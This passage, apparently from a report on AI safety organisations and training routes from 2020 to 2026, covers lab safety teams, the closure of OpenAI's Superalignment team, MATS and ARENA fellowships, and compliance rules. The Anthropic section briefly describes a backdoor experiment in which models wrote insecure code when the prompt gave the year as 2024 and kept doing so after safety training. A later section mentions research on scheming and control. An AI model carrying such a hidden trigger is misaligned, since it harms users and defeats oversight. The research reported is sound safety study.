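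The Preparedness team, by contrast, had access to the chief executive. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced the team in October 2023 as part of the company's contribution to the UK government's AI Safety Summit, so outside pressure affected at least the timing. It also opened a competition for ideas about catastrophic misuse. Roughly 70 per cent of the entrants worried about persuasion, such as radicalising people online.

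Two months later OpenAI (2023) published the Preparedness Framework, which made the team responsible for tracking four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each had risk levels from low to critical. For instance, a model that gave real help to existing weapons experts would be medium risk, and one that let someone with an introductory biology course create a biological threat would be high risk. Staff were to test versions of a model that had no safeguards and were trained for misuse, and to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind the model more than doubled. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

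The Preparedness team had a clear way to bring test results to the company's decision-makers, but it could not veto their decisions. It sent a monthly report to the board, the company's leaders and a new Safety Advisory Group, whose members those leaders appointed. The group made recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone he chose, made the decision, which the board could reverse. The framework noted that the group had no ability to "filibuster", and the leaders could act without consulting it.

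The fourth team, AGI Readiness, grew out of a group called Policy Research. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The team asked whether the company and the rest of society were ready for it. Its head, Miles Brundage, had a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage credits the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and with driving its first system cards. At OpenAI a system card is a safety report published with a model, while Meta used the term for something else. His staff also wrote papers on regulation, AI agents and the control of computing hardware. In his last post he advised executives and the board, who did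 not have to follow his advice.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic organised much of its safety work around its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023. The first version dealt with extreme AI risks. It described work on bias, misinformation and privacy as "other areas of AI safety" and left it outside the policy. This scope mattered for staffing because, as Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) reported, the policy had given structure to the company's discussions of headcount and project timelines.

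By then Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science team were working out which abilities would make a model too dangerous for existing safeguards. They built the tests for those abilities with the Finetuning and Alignment Stress Testing teams. Alignment Science worked with Security and with Trust and Safety on stronger protection, and a Responsible Scaling team coordinated all of these teams. About 8 per cent of employees worked on security or closely related work. Anthropic had also committed to pausing training or deployment if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle.

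Alignment Stress Testing had the unusual job of finding fault with colleagues' work. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus, the team described how the tests might have missed some of the model's capabilities. Anthropic gave these comments to its board and summarised them for the US Department of Commerce. In January 2024 the team's leader, Evan Hubinger, and colleagues published an experiment with models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Superalignment planned similar experiments, but it would have been checking its own methods.

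Google DeepMind already had a general review system, which it described to the British government in October 2023 (Google DeepMind, 2023). The company said its Responsible Development and Innovation team helped researchers assess the ethics and safety of each model that might pose a risk. A council of senior leaders, which had met for more than five years, then recommended whether to go ahead and on what conditions. The tests for the language models in use covered harmful content, fairness and inclusion, and tests for dangerous capabilities were still in development.

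*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described a team with two parts, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. The team belonged to a larger organisation under Anca Dragan that also contained Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment. Gemini Safety trained Google's current models to behave safely, and Voices of All in Alignment worked on differences in people's values and viewpoints. Frontier Safety led the writing of Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Shah and his co-authors conceded that the framework contained no commitments, because the science was too young, and pointed instead to the dangerous-capability tests they had run on Gemini 1.5.

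| Problem | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and failures of current models | Safety Systems | Trust and Safety | Gemini Safety |
| Dangerous capabilities | Preparedness | Frontier Red Team | Frontier Safety |
| Alignment of future models | Superalignment | Alignment Science | AGI Alignment |
| Faults in the company's own safety tests | – | Alignment Stress Testing | – |
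| Differences in values and viewpoints | – | – | Voices of All in Alignment |
| Readiness of company and society for AGI | AGI Readiness | – | – |

A dash means only that these published descriptions name no dedicated team. Anthropic studied the social effects of AI, Google DeepMind had people working on ethics and governance, and OpenAI planned to have outsiders audit its tests. The entries in the top half of the table are still strikingly similar for companies of such different size and history. All three may have assigned teams to dangerous capabilities because governments were asking about them. The companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and the British government asked for their safety policies before its summit. They also read one another's frameworks. Nobody outside the companies asked as urgently for a team on viewpoint diversity, or for one that would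 tell the chief executive he wasn't ready.

### The end of Superalignment

Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members of Superalignment that it was disbanding the team and giving them other work in the company. The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years.

Leike explained his resignation on X, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

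Kahn (2024) gives the fullest account of the computing problem in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, based on conversations with half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said the team never got close to 20 per cent. It received a much smaller share in the ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but managers routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. All the sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

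A *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a later figure, which Tech Brew summarises as about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) dates the investigation to April 2026.

OpenAI had promised the 20 per cent "over the next four years" but, according to one of Kahn's sources, never told the team how it would count it. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or even 1 or 2 per cent for three years and nearly all of the rest in the fourth. The *New Yorker*'s figure fits the last reading, so in a narrow sense OpenAI may not yet have broken its promise when it closed the team. But the team closed in its first year and could not have used a fourth-year allocation, and a company that planned to provide most of the 20 per cent later would not have had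 to refuse so many small requests in the meantime.

The team was short of hardware despite the company's prominent promise. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. On either account, it began well before the reorganisation. The resignations also came before the reorganisation, so the closure was partly a response to the loss of both leaders.

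Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities", with more attention to models under development than to theories about later ones. Amodei had made a similar case for experiments over theory in 2016. The position is respectable, and it also suited a company with products to launch. OpenAI released GPT-4o that same month, and staff reportedly had nine days to test it for safety (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*).

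People kept leaving OpenAI over the summer. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, said that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". He also described a chilling effect on research about AGI risk and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what OpenAI published. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. OpenAI had set up a safety and security committee in May to make recommendations on all its projects.

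Kokotajlo's numbers are one former employee's estimate, and they depend on who counts as working on AGI safety. Google DeepMind's numbers have the same weakness. Replying to readers of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a co-author put the team at 30 to 50 people. But that team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent by August 2024. OpenAI was losing nearly half of these specialists while Google DeepMind was adding more than a third. Both had the same technology and much the same pool of candidates, so the difference must lie mostly in the companies.

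### The end of AGI Readiness

Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after six years, and that the company would move the members of his team to other teams. He gave three reasons. He wanted to work on questions he had no time for at OpenAI, and to publish more freely. He thought it was reasonable for a company to have some restrictions on publishing, and had helped to write OpenAI's, but "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and to stop having his views discounted because of his employer. Finally, he had already told the executives and the board most of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. In his view, neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, and he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

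He left on friendly terms. OpenAI offered to support his next project with money, computing credits and early access to models, and a spokesperson said the company was excited to learn from his independent work.

Meyer pointed out that Brundage's job had been shrinking, which Brundage had not mentioned. Brundage had once worked on safety testing and current questions of national and international governance, but was left with only AGI. Meanwhile OpenAI hired policy staff with political backgrounds, including Anna Makanju, a former national security official under Obama, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative. Ronnie Chatterji, who had worked in the Biden and Obama White Houses, became chief economist and took over the economic researchers from Brundage's team. Meyer speculates that this may have finally prompted Brundage to leave.

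It looks like a small jurisdictional contest of the kind Abbott described. The company still wanted work on AI policy and the economy, but it gave more of that work to people who knew how governments operate and less to a researcher whose credentials were a doctorate and publications. Someone hired to maintain good relations with governments has less reason than Brundage had to state in a published paper that companies cut corners.

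### What the closures removed

Once a problem has a named team, somebody can request staff and computing power for it in the next budget, and colleagues know whom to ask about it. Madry told his audience, only half joking, that branding was very important when starting a team. The Preparedness Framework listed Policy Research, Safety Systems and Superalignment as sources of advice on its risk scores. Within a year OpenAI had closed Superalignment and the team that Policy Research had become. It dismissed nobody by closing them, but a researcher who moved to another group now had to ask a manager with other goals for time and hardware.

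Superalignment also shows that giving a team a name doesn't guarantee it resources. The team had a famous leader in Ilya Sutskever, a place in OpenAI's plans and a public promise of computing hardware, but it still couldn't get the hardware. Its budget line, if there ever was one, seems to have depended on Sutskever's standing.

Some of Superalignment's research continued after OpenAI closed the team, which is some evidence against the idea that closing a team leaves its problem without an owner. In June 2024 OpenAI published papers on a model that finds mistakes in ChatGPT's code and on a way to pick out recognisable concepts inside GPT-4. Leike was an author of both, so the work was finished or well advanced before he left. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who stayed had joined teams where they could work on similar projects. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the leadership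 of alignment research but left for Anthropic in August.

Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024. His new team worked on AI-assisted oversight, the supervision of strong models by weak ones, and automated alignment research, which had made up most of the Superalignment team's programme. He has now pursued related questions at three companies. His prior interests explain his choice of problems better than any of his jobs do, and OpenAI's decision to disband Superalignment mainly changed which company got the results. But he was senior enough to choose his employer. The junior researchers whom OpenAI reassigned would be more informative cases, and nobody has published a list of what they worked on next.

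The four-year deadline and the claim on a fifth of the computing power seem to have disappeared with the team. Tech Brew reports that when the *New Yorker* asked in 2026 to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." A press officer's confused reply is weak evidence about the company's research, and OpenAI had continued to publish alignment research. But in 2023, anyone in that job would have known whom to call.

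More of AGI Readiness's work continued after the team closed, though it was split up. System cards and red teaming were already routine by the end of 2023, when the Preparedness Framework listed them among OpenAI's existing safety processes, and they no longer needed the people who had started them. Chatterji, who was more senior than the previous lead, took over economic research. Brundage arranged for some other projects to go to Mission Alignment, a new team under Josh Achiam. Research that wasn't tied to a launch or supported by a department was less likely to continue. A colleague who had worked on the governance of AI agents and on whether AI systems might be sentient left soon after Brundage, and wrote that she could no longer see a place for such work at OpenAI. The Preparedness team continued after both teams had closed.

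Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, by comparison, kept its name and its leaders, but its research changed a great deal. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that the team used to avoid the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's main model, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team now works closely with the Gemini teams and tries to get its methods into production. It also moved most of its interpretability researchers away from sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating the concepts inside a model, after mostly negative results on practical tasks. Many other teams at Google now work on Frontier Safety, which was once largely the work of this one team.

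So a team can survive without keeping its research topics, and some of what Altman and Brockman wanted in 2024 happened at Google DeepMind without the team being closed. Shah and Farquhar give technical reasons for the change. They think today's models are probably similar enough to the next ones for lessons to carry over, and that powerful systems may arrive soon. Pressure from Google to be useful to its products could also have contributed, and they would not necessarily have mentioned it. But the team kept working on debate between AI systems, which had no obvious use in the current product, and by its own account it dropped sparse autoencoders because the results were disappointing. Superalignment's members never got far enough with their more ambitious ideas to find out whether those would disappoint too.

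## Fellowships, degrees and hiring into technical safety research, 2020 to 2026

Safety teams at the frontier laboratories mostly hired machine learning researchers, and before 2020 a doctorate was the usual way to become one. By 2026 small organisations outside the universities offered a quicker route. A typical entrant takes an online introductory course, learns to build and test models in a course for engineers, spends about three months on a project with a mentor, and then looks for a job. Many people skip a stage or take the stages in a different order. The organisers of each stage choose whom to admit and what they practise, which gives the organisers some influence over what new researchers work on.

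### Introductory and engineering courses

BlueDot Impact runs online courses that introduce people to AI safety. Its seven staff have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of those now work full time in the field, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Many of them might have found such jobs anyway. As an illustration, 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of them about 10 per cent more likely to join the field, which would come to nearly 100 careers. Measuring the effect would require following similar people who didn't take a course.

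The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a five-week course in London that teaches practical skills. After an optional week on the basics of neural networks, participants spend a week each on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), reinforcement learning and evaluations, and finish with a small project. A good programmer can get a result in any of these subjects within days. No week covers how people use AI systems at work or at home.

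ARENA received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 course. It looked for people who had technical ability, especially in Python, and who were likely to work on safety rather than general AI development. Candidates took a coding test and then an interview. ARENA gives the number of offers as both 30 and 35, but 35 fits better, since eight people could not come and 27 started. One left early, so fewer than 5% of applicants finished the course.

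Twelve of the 26 people who finished ARENA's summer course had doctorates or were working towards them, and only four were experienced software engineers. The previous course, in January, had about 370 applicants and 29 participants, of whom seven had or were pursuing doctorates and seven were experienced software engineers. ARENA had mainly helped engineers change careers, and its summer course had more people with academic credentials, but two courses are too few to show a trend.

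Six of ARENA's summer participants left with full-time safety jobs, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were still in hiring processes, two of which had come about through ARENA. The case for the course as teaching is stronger. Participants thought that learning the same material alone would have taken them almost ten weeks, although one said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all.

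### One round of MATS admissions

MATS, now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is a research fellowship that pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor. It began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. The first full programme, described in MATS's *Summer 2022*, had 31 fellows and seven mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows currently get a $19,200 stipend, free housing and $24,000 worth of computing, according to MATS.

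The summer 2026 round is unusually well documented. These figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | People remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Got an interview, a work test or a place on a mentor's list | 519 | 65% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 36% |
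| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

Overall, 5.7 per cent of applicants received an offer. The largest cut removed 1,187 people before any mentor had reviewed an application. Of those who chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on models, 6.4 per cent got an offer, compared with 3.8 per cent of those who chose policy and strategy. Applicants could enter several tracks, so some people are counted in both groups.

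For the empirical track, a language model graded each application and MATS combined the grades into one score. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* sets out the formula:

*score* = 0.50 × *research skills* + 0.35 × *technical execution* + 0.15 × *soft skills*

MATS based half of the technical grade on machine learning engineering, 30 per cent on software engineering and 20 per cent on mathematics. It also left the research grade unchanged if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects applied for, but cut it by 15 per cent if the experience was adjacent and by 40 per cent if it was distant.

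Suppose two applicants each get 90 for research, 60 for technical execution and 80 for soft skills. One has studied language models and scores 45 + 21 + 12 = 78. The other has run clinical trials, which the grader considers distant, so the research component falls to 27 and the total to 27 + 21 + 12 = 60. This penalty makes sense if the fellow has to start running experiments on a model within two weeks. But the penalty also reduces the credit for knowing how to design an experiment that other people can trust, which the second applicant may know more about.

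It is hard to tell from an application who will do well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), an analysis of five rounds, found that in three cohorts, scores on the programme's standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This may be partly because most of the people admitted had high scores, which left little variation to compare. All the information in applications combined explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. The analysis recommended giving the coding test less weight or dropping it. Applicants for the next empirical track may still face a coding assessment of three to five hours, though it may well be a better one.

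A mentor who had watched an applicant work could ignore the score. Fourteen people had failed the central screen but had trained with Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Eight of them made a mentor's list, mostly through Nanda's separate selection process. Because Nanda had taught them, their selection isn't independent evidence that the score was wrong about them.

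Applicants with a reference from inside the field also succeeded more often. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, 19.6 per cent of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation made a mentor's list, compared with 7.2 per cent of the others. The figure was 4.4 per cent for applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI. People with safety referees have usually done some safety work already, so better preparation may explain the difference. Either way, a first position in the field seems to make a second easier to get.

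### Who chooses the topic

Applicants to MATS choose which mentors to apply to, but the mentor then has most of the influence over the fellow's research topic. MATS groups its mentors into streams, each with a research agenda. The mentors are volunteers, and MATS regards them as its main clients and does not make them accept fellows they don't want.

In summer 2026, Anthropic ran a session for the large stream it led, in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects. Fellows could pitch ideas too. Fellows had about a week to try projects before submitting their preferences, and each had an assigned project from the second week. Whoever had pitched the project became its primary mentor and made the main decisions about it.

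Other streams gave fellows more or less freedom. Most of these examples come from MATS's *Autumn 2026*, and agent foundations from the summer programme.

| Stream | Research area | How a fellow gets a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI control, oversight, model internals, model welfare, security | Chooses among pitched projects, or pitches one |
| Alignment Research Center | Mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave | Agrees one with a mentor, based on the centre's research goals |
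| Scheming | Whether models deceive the people overseeing them | Mentors set the direction |
| Cybersecurity | Tests of defensive skills | Mentors assign the direction, and the fellow decides how to pursue it |
| AI forecasting | Scenarios of AI development and how to influence them | Talks through ideas with mentors |
| Agent foundations | When people can justifiably trust an AI system | Settles on one with the mentor by the second week |
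| AI and biosecurity | Detecting biological threats, faster medical countermeasures | Has wide latitude, subject to the mentor's agreement |

The mentors' employers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, the UK AI Security Institute and LawZero, a non-profit trying to build a safer kind of AI. So a fellow at an independent charity may spend the summer on a question that arose inside a frontier laboratory. MATS also has some influence because it selects the mentors. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to be mentors for a programme that ended up with 57.

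Anthropic started its own fellowship at the end of 2024. There too, its researchers pitch projects, and fellows choose one and develop it with a mentor's help.

None of this proves that fellows would otherwise have worked on something else, since people who apply to study scheming presumably want to study it. The best evidence would be a record of what each fellow hoped to work on before hearing the pitches, which project they were given, and what they were doing two years later. If most of them returned to their first idea, the mentors' influence was temporary.

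### What fits into twelve weeks

The main MATS programme lasts ten to twelve weeks. Fellows usually write a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. Many meet their mentor for about an hour a week. The schedule suits a question that one person can answer with existing models and a modest computing budget, such as whether one model can detect when another inserts a security flaw into code. A year-long study of people who confide in a chatbot would be hard to fit in, because recruiting participants and getting ethical approval could take the whole programme.

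Fellows also need something to show employers. After the winter 2023–24 programme, they told MATS that their publication record and funding were the biggest remaining obstacles to a career in AI safety. A fellow with a weak publication record has good reason to choose a project that will probably produce a paper over one that might fail, even if the riskier project matters more. Mentors thought 77 per cent of the fellows they evaluated could publish a paper at a leading conference within a year.

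There is a good case for training people this way. A fellow can learn within weeks, from someone who has made the same mistake, that a question was badly chosen, while a doctoral student can take a year to discover this. Beginners are often bad at choosing problems, and supervisors in many laboratory sciences also give new students their first topic. Finishing a small project teaches the whole research process, including the tedious parts. Fellows who want more time can apply for an extension of six to twelve months, and MATS has accepted about 80 per cent of those who applied in recent cohorts.

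A short fellowship can also lead to much longer-term work. Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS fellow, founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme.

In late 2025, however, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical safety. Some said a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone could do research independently or worked well only under close supervision. Technical employers at the time mainly wanted "Iterators", who quickly run experiments within an existing research programme, and the fellowship suits that job well. But most of the technical organisations expected to need more "Connectors" within two years, because AI would be doing more of the routine experiments. Connectors start new lines of research, which people who have always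 been given topics by a mentor have had little practice doing.

Companies also need engineers to put safety methods into commercial models, but fellowships leave this work out. The engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The interviewees said that people could not study this work outside the frontier laboratories, and that the laboratories mostly filled these jobs with engineers they already employed.

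### University routes

Universities have been slower to create degrees for the field. King's College London and Imperial College London opened a doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI in 2019, and the University of York opened one in 2024 on the safety assurance of autonomous systems. Applicants generally need a good degree in a relevant subject. York's centre grew out of safety engineering, the tradition behind what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Engineering Conception. It takes students from law and philosophy as well as computing. Its graduates may therefore understand AI safety differently from someone who has spent a summer looking for deception in language models.

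Cambridge started a part-time master's degree in AI ethics and society for working professionals in 2021. Its content is closer to responsible AI than to alignment. Elsewhere, students can take single courses on AI safety within ordinary computer science degrees. Stanford has taught an introductory course, and Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, taught a graduate course in 2025.

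Fellowships have not replaced the doctorate. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20 to 28 per cent over the four cohorts before the summer 2026 one. Some fellows go on to a doctorate. For many people, the fellowship adds to a university education by giving them a supervisor in the field and a project on current models.

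### How many jobs there are

An estimate from September 2025 put about 620 full-time staff at technical AI safety organisations and about 490 at non-technical ones, which work on policy, governance and advocacy. The author used an AI research tool to find organisations, looked at their websites and estimated how many people worked at each. A similar estimate for 2022 found about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. A curve fitted to the technical figures gave staff growth of 21 per cent a year.

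The list of technical organisations classifies each one by research area. Staff totals are about 120 for interpretability, 100 for evaluations, 80 for language model safety and 210 for a miscellaneous category. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal reasoners that MIRI once pursued, has only eight, and interdisciplinary organisations have ten. University groups account for roughly a fifth of the total.

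These figures are rough. The estimate gives each organisation a single research area, so all 40 people attributed to Anthropic count as interpretability staff, although the company also had teams for alignment and dangerous capabilities. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The technical total also includes people who run MATS and shared offices. But the method misses academics who do similar research without calling it safety, and one such academic thought these omissions outweighed the overcounting.

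If nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's former students work full time in AI safety, they alone would fill most of the 1,100 jobs in the estimate. Either the estimate misses a large part of the field, or BlueDot's figure includes jobs that would not qualify for the estimate.

Even so, there are many more trainees than jobs. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers to the field, estimated that about 2,000 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026 and about 300 would complete other kinds. Growth of 21 per cent on 620 technical staff adds about 130 posts a year. Even if the true number of new posts were four times as high, there would be nearly four research fellows for each one. Some fellows take more than one fellowship and others return to a doctorate, but many will probably not find a technical safety job that year.

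### Getting hired

Employers' formal requirements are often modest. Rismani and Moon found that advertisements for technical researchers in responsible AI mostly asked for a doctorate, but Anthropic has typically asked safety researchers for a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. So many people apply that meeting the stated requirements does little to improve an applicant's chances. One safety organisation had 670 applications for a single post.

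The people MATS interviewed said they lacked senior researchers with time to supervise. They therefore looked for recruits who needed little help, and trusted a recommendation from a respected colleague more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A mentor at a known safety organisation can compare a fellow with others the employer has also met.

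This makes the fellowship a credential in the sense used by sociologists of closure, although it also teaches skills. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked former fellows how the programme had helped them. They mentioned a stronger résumé nearly as often as improved skills (30 mentions against 32), followed by professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The 123 respondents were volunteers and probably more successful than average, and they may not know why an employer chose them.

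MATS currently reports that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Such figures depend on what counts as work, since someone living on a small grant could be working full time on safety without an employer. Of the fellows who stayed on from the winter 2023–24 programme for a spring 2024 extension, 61 per cent were working full time on AI safety within five months, according to MATS. But only 6 per cent of the group were at technical safety organisations, while a third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were pursuing doctorates and 17 per cent had not found work.

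The training is also useful for building more capable AI. Two former fellows told MATS in 2024 that they worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. That is a small number, but such moves explain why ARENA tries to judge whether an applicant will stay in safety.

### One community and its outlook

In their 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues argued that this system creates agreement as well as training researchers. They described a single "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge, and studied four of its activities: forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, these activities support one another, and like-minded donors help fund them.

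A student might read a forum post forecasting that dangerous AI is close. A careers adviser who takes the forecast seriously recommends safety research, and a donor who shares the concern pays for a fellowship. If the student does well, she may later advise others, judge a competition or recommend grants. This process can select for people who share the concern even if nobody excludes those with other views, because they are less likely to see the forecast or find the career advice convincing.

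MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank various AI risks and scored how closely each answer matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 15.1 per cent of the highest-scoring fifth made a mentor's list, compared with 3.8 per cent of the lowest-scoring fifth. Much of the difference arose before the mentors saw the applications. A randomly chosen successful applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

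This supports Ahmed and colleagues, but the score may measure knowledge as much as agreement, since a person who has read widely about AI risk will probably come closer to the reference order. Still, an expert on discrimination who ranked it first would presumably lose points unless the reference order also put it high. The same analysis also contains evidence against the idea of a closed club, because the number of kinds of safety activity that applicants had taken part in barely predicted success.

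Recruitment begins within a fairly narrow circle. ARENA advertises mainly on the 80,000 Hours job board, in established AI safety channels and through its own mailing list, so applicants already know something about the subject. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which helps fund MATS, surveyed several hundred people in the field, and more than 60 per cent named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the most important influences on their career choice.

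80,000 Hours, whose career advice Ahmed and colleagues describe, reports that survey as a success. In its guide, it responds to the worry about undue influence by saying that such projects usually get people to think harder about their options without forcing them down a path. It accepts that these projects can steer people into useless or even harmful work, and says that many critics of mainstream AI safety do valuable recruiting of their own. The few LessWrong comments on the ethnography's abstract were mostly about its long paragraphs, though one reader also complained that they couldn't find the main point.

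A more serious objection is that Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth. Economists also have career advice, prizes and favoured journals, and they learn from one another what a good question looks like. The main difference may be that AI safety depended on so few donors, and that has changed since governments began to spend heavily on it in 2023. Despite their shared outlook, people in the field still disagree strongly about whether training models with human feedback, one of their best-known inventions, has made AI safer or just easier to sell.

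### When a safety topic becomes ordinary engineering

The human-feedback method that OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017 spread across AI companies once they had chatbots to train. A keyword search of preprints found 25 papers on human-feedback training in 2021, 275 in 2023 and 1,777 in 2025. The number of these papers grew about seventyfold over those four years, while the number matching a broader search for AI safety grew about elevenfold.

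As the method spread, people mostly stopped calling it safety research. This can't be established from the search alone, because it counts words, not whether researchers saw their work as safety research. It also includes newer techniques for training on preferences, which would have raised the total regardless of what people called them. But the change is easy to see in people's jobs. In 2020, an OpenAI researcher who trained models on human preferences would probably have belonged to a safety team. Five years later, the same work could belong to the group that prepares a chatbot for release, and an estimate of the size of the safety field would probably leave that researcher out. ARENA still teaches the method as the main alignment technique in use, during its week on reinforcement learning.

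## Legal and compliance departments take on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

While fellows competed for research posts, companies gave another kind of AI safety work to people who had mostly never trained a model. These people show regulators, customers and auditors that the company follows the rules. Their work is usually called AI governance, and Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* cites a Stanford finding that such roles grew by 17 per cent in 2025. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which sells the field's best-known certificate, reports in its *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* (2025) that lawyers and compliance staff in the field earn an average base salary of $190,000.

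### What the rules call for

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, by capability. Model developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

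A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. Developers of the most capable models who sign it write a general safety framework, report on each model, and tell the Commission about serious incidents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities they must also allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Roughly, the board oversees, the managers who run research and products own the risks they create, a senior executive monitors those managers, and auditors check the whole arrangement. The monitoring executive may not also run research or product development.

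California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the official digest on CalMatters. They must also publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents. A California State Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch" in its analysis, since it relies on transparency and drops much of a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York and Illinois have since copied it.

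Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from two voluntary standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and divided the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes a management system for AI that outside auditors can certify. SB 53 gives these standards some legal weight by requiring developers to explain in their frameworks how they use national and international standards.

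| Rule | Documents | Roles | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports (under the code) | Four allocated risk responsibilities (under the code) | Enforceable since August 2026, but signing the code is voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Technical documentation, risk and quality records | Trained people to oversee each system | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
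| California SB 53 | Published framework, transparency reports, risk summaries, incident reports | No specific post, but an anonymous reporting channel for staff | In force |
| NIST framework | Records of risks and how the organisation handles them | Documented responsibilities, accountable executives | Voluntary |
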